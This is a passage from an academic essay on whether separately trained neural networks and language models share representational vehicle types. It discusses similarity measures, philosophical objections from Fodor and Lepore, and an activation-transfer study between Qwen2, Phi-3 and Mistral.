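Whether networks develop similar geometry may also depend on the task. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a broad range of new networks. Networks that categorised colours arranged them consistently and in a way that matched human judgements. In networks that categorised faces, the arrangement could vary from one network to another. A likely reason is that some colours are naturally closer than others, whereas learning to tell people apart doesn't determine whether Ann's face should be closer to Bob's or to Carol's.

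The networks that categorised faces might still share vehicle types. Suppose two networks both have a separate tight cluster for each of Ann, Bob and Carol. In one network, Ann's cluster is 1 unit from Bob's and 3 from Carol's. In the other, it is 3 units from Bob's and 1 from Carol's. Bob's and Carol's clusters are 3 units apart in both. The correlation between the distances (1, 3, 3) and (3, 1, 3) is −0.5, although both networks separate the same three people. Shea accepts that clusters with the same contents can have different arrangements, so he doesn't treat a high correlation as necessary for sharing vehicle types. He also points out that the method compares all the clusters in a layer at once. It can't show whether two networks share one particular type, such as a type for plural subjects.

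### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Laakso and Cottrell were answering a challenge that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised in 1992 against Paul Churchland, another philosopher. Churchland had argued that the closeness of two states in activation space measures how similar they are in meaning. Fodor and Lepore asked how we could tell whether two people had the same space. The two spaces would need the same dimensions. If each dimension stands for a property, we have to decide when two dimensions mean the same thing, which is the kind of question the theory was supposed to answer.

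Laakso and Cottrell replied that points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distances from the other points in its own space, so nobody needs to interpret the dimensions.

Fodor and Lepore still denied that similar geometry guarantees similar content. Shea describes their 1999 argument that if dimensions have meanings, adding a neuron to a layer adds a dimension of meaning. A space with dimensions for "wet" and "drinkable" would then differ in content from one with dimensions for "wet", "drinkable" and "H₂O". States in layers of different sizes could therefore never have the same content, however similar the distances between states were in each layer.

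Shea replies that the argument about dimensions assumes each neuron stands for a property. If clusters carry the contents, a layer with three neurons and a layer with ten can sort the same samples into the same clusters, with the same contents. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that distances alone determine content. Suppose a network that classifies wines as red or white has the same four vectors as network A. If we pair the wines with A's inputs in the right order, the distances match perfectly, but the wine network represents nothing about grammar.

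Shea can accept this example because distances have a more limited role in his theory than in Laakso and Cottrell's. He uses them to identify vehicles, but determines what a cluster represents from the properties its inputs share. He also notes that Laakso and Cottrell restricted their method to networks that give the same answers for the same samples. For such networks, he sees no basis for assigning different contents to matching clusters, so a high score is evidence of shared contents as well as shared vehicles.

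Fodor and Lepore also argued that two states can be similar in content only if states can be identical in content. Shea agrees, but he thinks identity is possible. Two networks with the same layout and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would match exactly. On his own theory, clusters in two networks can also have exactly the same content even when the distances between clusters differ, because those distances are not part of the content.

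Two networks that receive the same samples can get a high score even if they detect different things. In the tank story, a network seemed to detect tanks but had learned to detect morning light, because all the tanks in the original photographs appeared in the morning. A second network that really did detect tanks could form the same two clusters from those photographs, giving the pair a high score, but the two networks would classify a tank photographed in the afternoon differently. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related concern about representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by the similarities among their internal states. They show that it can lead researchers to draw incorrect conclusions about mechanisms when the systems process complex stimuli. In the tank case, researchers could address the problem by testing both networks on photographs in which tanks and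 morning light don't always go together.

Laakso and Cottrell's measure also gives a distance the same weight everywhere in a layer. Shea suggests that researchers check how the next layer responds, which would help with this problem. If we measure the distance between two vectors by the difference it makes to the next layer, plural and singular vectors are about 4 apart in B but no more than about 0.2 apart in C. This version would distinguish B from C, which the original measure treats as identical.

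### Convergence among larger models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as different models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Landau and Keren explain how Huh and colleagues measured this. Let *K*_f(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) be the similarity between model *f*'s internal states for the inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, and let *K*_g be the same for model *g*. The models are aligned to the extent that *K*_f and *K*_g agree across pairs of inputs. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as models became larger and did better on standard tests, even when the models had different architectures or processed different kinds of data. They suggested that all capable models approximate the structure of a single underlying reality.

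Landau and Keren reply that alignment doesn't determine content. Suppose Fodor's badly lit horse puts two models into the state that dogs normally produce. The models are aligned, but that doesn't settle whether the state represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses. This is a strong objection to claims about what the models represent, but a weaker one to shared vehicle types, because two models could share a type whatever it represents.

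Landau and Keren also describe a more direct challenge to the measurements. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues argued that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations between activations and the properties researchers study. When they controlled for this, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared. They took the modest alignment that remained to show that models converge on local structures relevant to their tasks. This local convergence might be enough for shared vehicle types. For example, two models could share a type for plural subjects if they processed those subjects alike, even if the rest of their activation spaces had little in common.

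*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* illustrates why these measurements need a baseline. It compares the middle layers of two trained language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and then compares versions of the two models with random weights. It uses three measures. Centred kernel alignment compares the similarities that each model assigns to pairs of inputs. Procrustes analysis rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible, so it would find the 45-degree rotation between networks A and B. The third measure counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the other.

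| Measure | Trained models | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes analysis | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

On two of the measures, models with random weights were much more alike than trained models. The author attributes this to a few extremely large activations in the trained models, which dominate both measures. The nearest-neighbour measure is less sensitive to these activations because it depends only on which inputs are closest. This explanation is plausible, but the author decided to rely on the nearest-neighbour measure after seeing the problem with the others. Without the comparison with random weights, a score of 0.8 would have looked like strong evidence of shared geometry.

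Similar geometry in separately trained models also needs an explanation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that patterns of relations inside a model can match patterns outside it by coincidence, or because both match some third pattern. One of his examples is work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models trained only on text, arranged colour words in a way that modestly resembled the relations between the colours themselves. The models may have learned this arrangement from how people write about colours.

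The three models need not have closely resembled one another. If two models each had a correlation of 0.5 with the relations between colours, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

Williams is concerned with content, where it matters a great deal whether a model represents colours or only patterns in the use of colour words. But learning from similar texts doesn't count against two networks sharing vehicle types. It may well be why they share them, just as two clocks may have the same mechanism because they came from the same workshop.

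Similar models might also share relations between directions. Williams mentions a recurrent language model in which the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Another model could have the same pattern even if the numbers in its step were quite different. Rotating the whole space would preserve the pattern, just as it preserves the distances in A and B.

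### Moving a state from one language model to another

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* also tested whether a state from one model could have an effect in another. Three of the four models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, process each word using only the text up to that point. The fourth, FLAN-T5-base, has an encoder that can also use later text at every position.

The author first trained a small network for each pair of models to translate the source model's middle-layer vector for a sentence or question into the target model's vector for the same text. The author then tested each network on 20 new questions. A translation counted as correct if it was closer to the target model's own vector for that question than to its vectors for the other 19, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

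The author next put the translated vector into the target model while it was generating text. The target received only the prompt "Answer:". At the end of this prompt, after a middle layer, the author replaced the model's activation vector with the translation of the source model's vector for a question. The target then wrote up to 25 text tokens. The author converted this text into a vector and checked whether it was closest to the target's own vector for the original question. As a control, the author repeated the procedure with the translated vector for a different question.

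| Source and target | Correct translations | Correct matches after transfer | Matches in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The translation results show that the three similar models keep some of the same information about a question. A translation network with random weights did little better than chance, so training the network mattered. But the study had no control in which the *source* model was untrained. An untrained model still produces different vectors for different questions, and a trained translation network might be able to use those differences. The failure with FLAN-T5 is some evidence against this, since it shows that the method does not succeed automatically. Even so, picking the right question out of 20 might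 require only rough information about its topic.

The transfer results are closer to what we need, because they involve an effect on the target model. Each pair of models was tested in 30 trials, using ten questions with three random seeds each. The 23.3% success rate for Qwen2 and Phi-3 is therefore seven successes. The reported p-value for the difference, corrected for the three pairs tested, is 0.047. If one of those seven trials had failed, it would have been about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The seven successes could also have come from as few as three questions. The result is worth following up, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

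Phi-3's text usually did not answer the original question. After the transfer of "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about calculating the area of a triangle. After a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about the number of legs that animals have. The author concludes that the experiment transferred a vehicle but not its meaning. This is reasonably cautious about content, but it may claim too much about the vehicle. The vector in Phi-3 was a new occurrence with different numbers, so if the models shared anything, it was a type. To show that they shared this type, the author would have needed to find out what the original vector did in Qwen2, but the experiment measured only what the translated vector did in Phi-3.

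If the two models share a type, it is probably a broad one. A type for questions about how many parts something has would fit the bicycle example better than one for bicycles or wheels.

The failures with Mistral show that accurate translation does not guarantee an effect on behaviour, since the translations into Mistral were at least as accurate as the one into Phi-3. But Mistral may still have the types that the other models have. The failures could be because the models differ in size and in whether developers had trained them to follow instructions, or because the layer chosen in Mistral was unsuitable.

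### When a translation discovers a shared type

A flexible enough translation can make two unrelated networks appear to match. For example, a linear translation between two layers of two neurons each, with a constant added to each result, has six adjustable numbers. That is enough to turn any three vectors that don't lie on a line into any other three. Matching three of network A's vectors to three of network B's would therefore show nothing, because three random vectors would match just as well. A fourth pair would be the first real test. For layers of 1,000 neurons, a perfect match on the first 1,001 pairs would usually be just as uninformative.

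Testing the translation on new inputs solves this problem, but a powerful translation could still create the plural state instead of finding it in the source network. Suppose the source network stores only the spelling of the subject. The translation could learn that words ending in "s" are usually plural and produce B's plural vector for thousands of new words, even though nothing in the source network groups plural subjects together. Flexible mappings between a network and an algorithm raise the same difficulty.

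To guard against it, a researcher can check that the state has a causal role in the source network, and then see whether the translation preserves that role. Let *T* be the translation from one network to another, and let *F*_A and *F*_B be what the rest of each network does with an activation vector. If *T* preserves the causal role of a vector *h*, then

*F*_B(*T*(*h*)) ≈ *F*_A(*h*).

This should hold when the researcher edits *h* as well as when an input produces it. Suppose she changes A's first plural vector from (2, 0) to (0.5, 1.5). A's result falls from 2 to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so A now writes "is". The 45-degree rotation translates the edited vector as (−0.71, 1.41). With B's weights, the result is −0.71 × 1.41 ≈ −1, so B also writes "is". With C's weights, the result stays at 1.41. The test shows that A and B use the state in the same way and that C uses it differently.

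Two language models rarely assign the same probabilities to every word, so a researcher would have to compare how an edit changes those probabilities in each model. If editing the source model's state makes "is" more likely and "are" less likely, the translated edit should do the same in the target model.

Even if a translation passes this test, someone could deny that the networks share a vehicle type. The English word "dog" and the French word "chien" translate each other well and have much the same use in their own languages, but they are different words. A poem printed in two typefaces, however, is still the same poem. To conclude that the networks share a vehicle type, we need a reason to think that translating between them is more like changing the typeface than changing the language.

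There is good reason to say that A and B share a vehicle type. The rotation between them preserves every distance and works equally well in reverse. It also applies the same rule to every state, including those the researcher has not examined. A dictionary needs a separate entry for each word, so knowing the French for "dog" doesn't let someone work out the French for "cat".

Other networks may be harder to classify. Suppose one network has a single cluster for plural subjects, while a second has separate clusters for plural animals and plural objects. We can translate from the second network to the first by merging the two clusters. But if the first keeps no other record of the difference between animals and objects, no translation from the first to the second can recover it. The networks share a broad type for plural subjects, and the second also has two finer types that the first lacks.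 The transfer study tested each pair of language models in only one direction, so it could have missed important differences of this kind.

There may be no exact point at which a translation becomes too complicated to count as finding a shared type. But shared types were supposed to provide one explanation of why different networks succeed, so we can compare translations by how well they help us do that. With a simple rule like the rotation, an explanation of how A chooses its verbs also explains how B does. If the translation needs a separate entry for every state, we have to explain each network's success separately and then add a long list of which states correspond.
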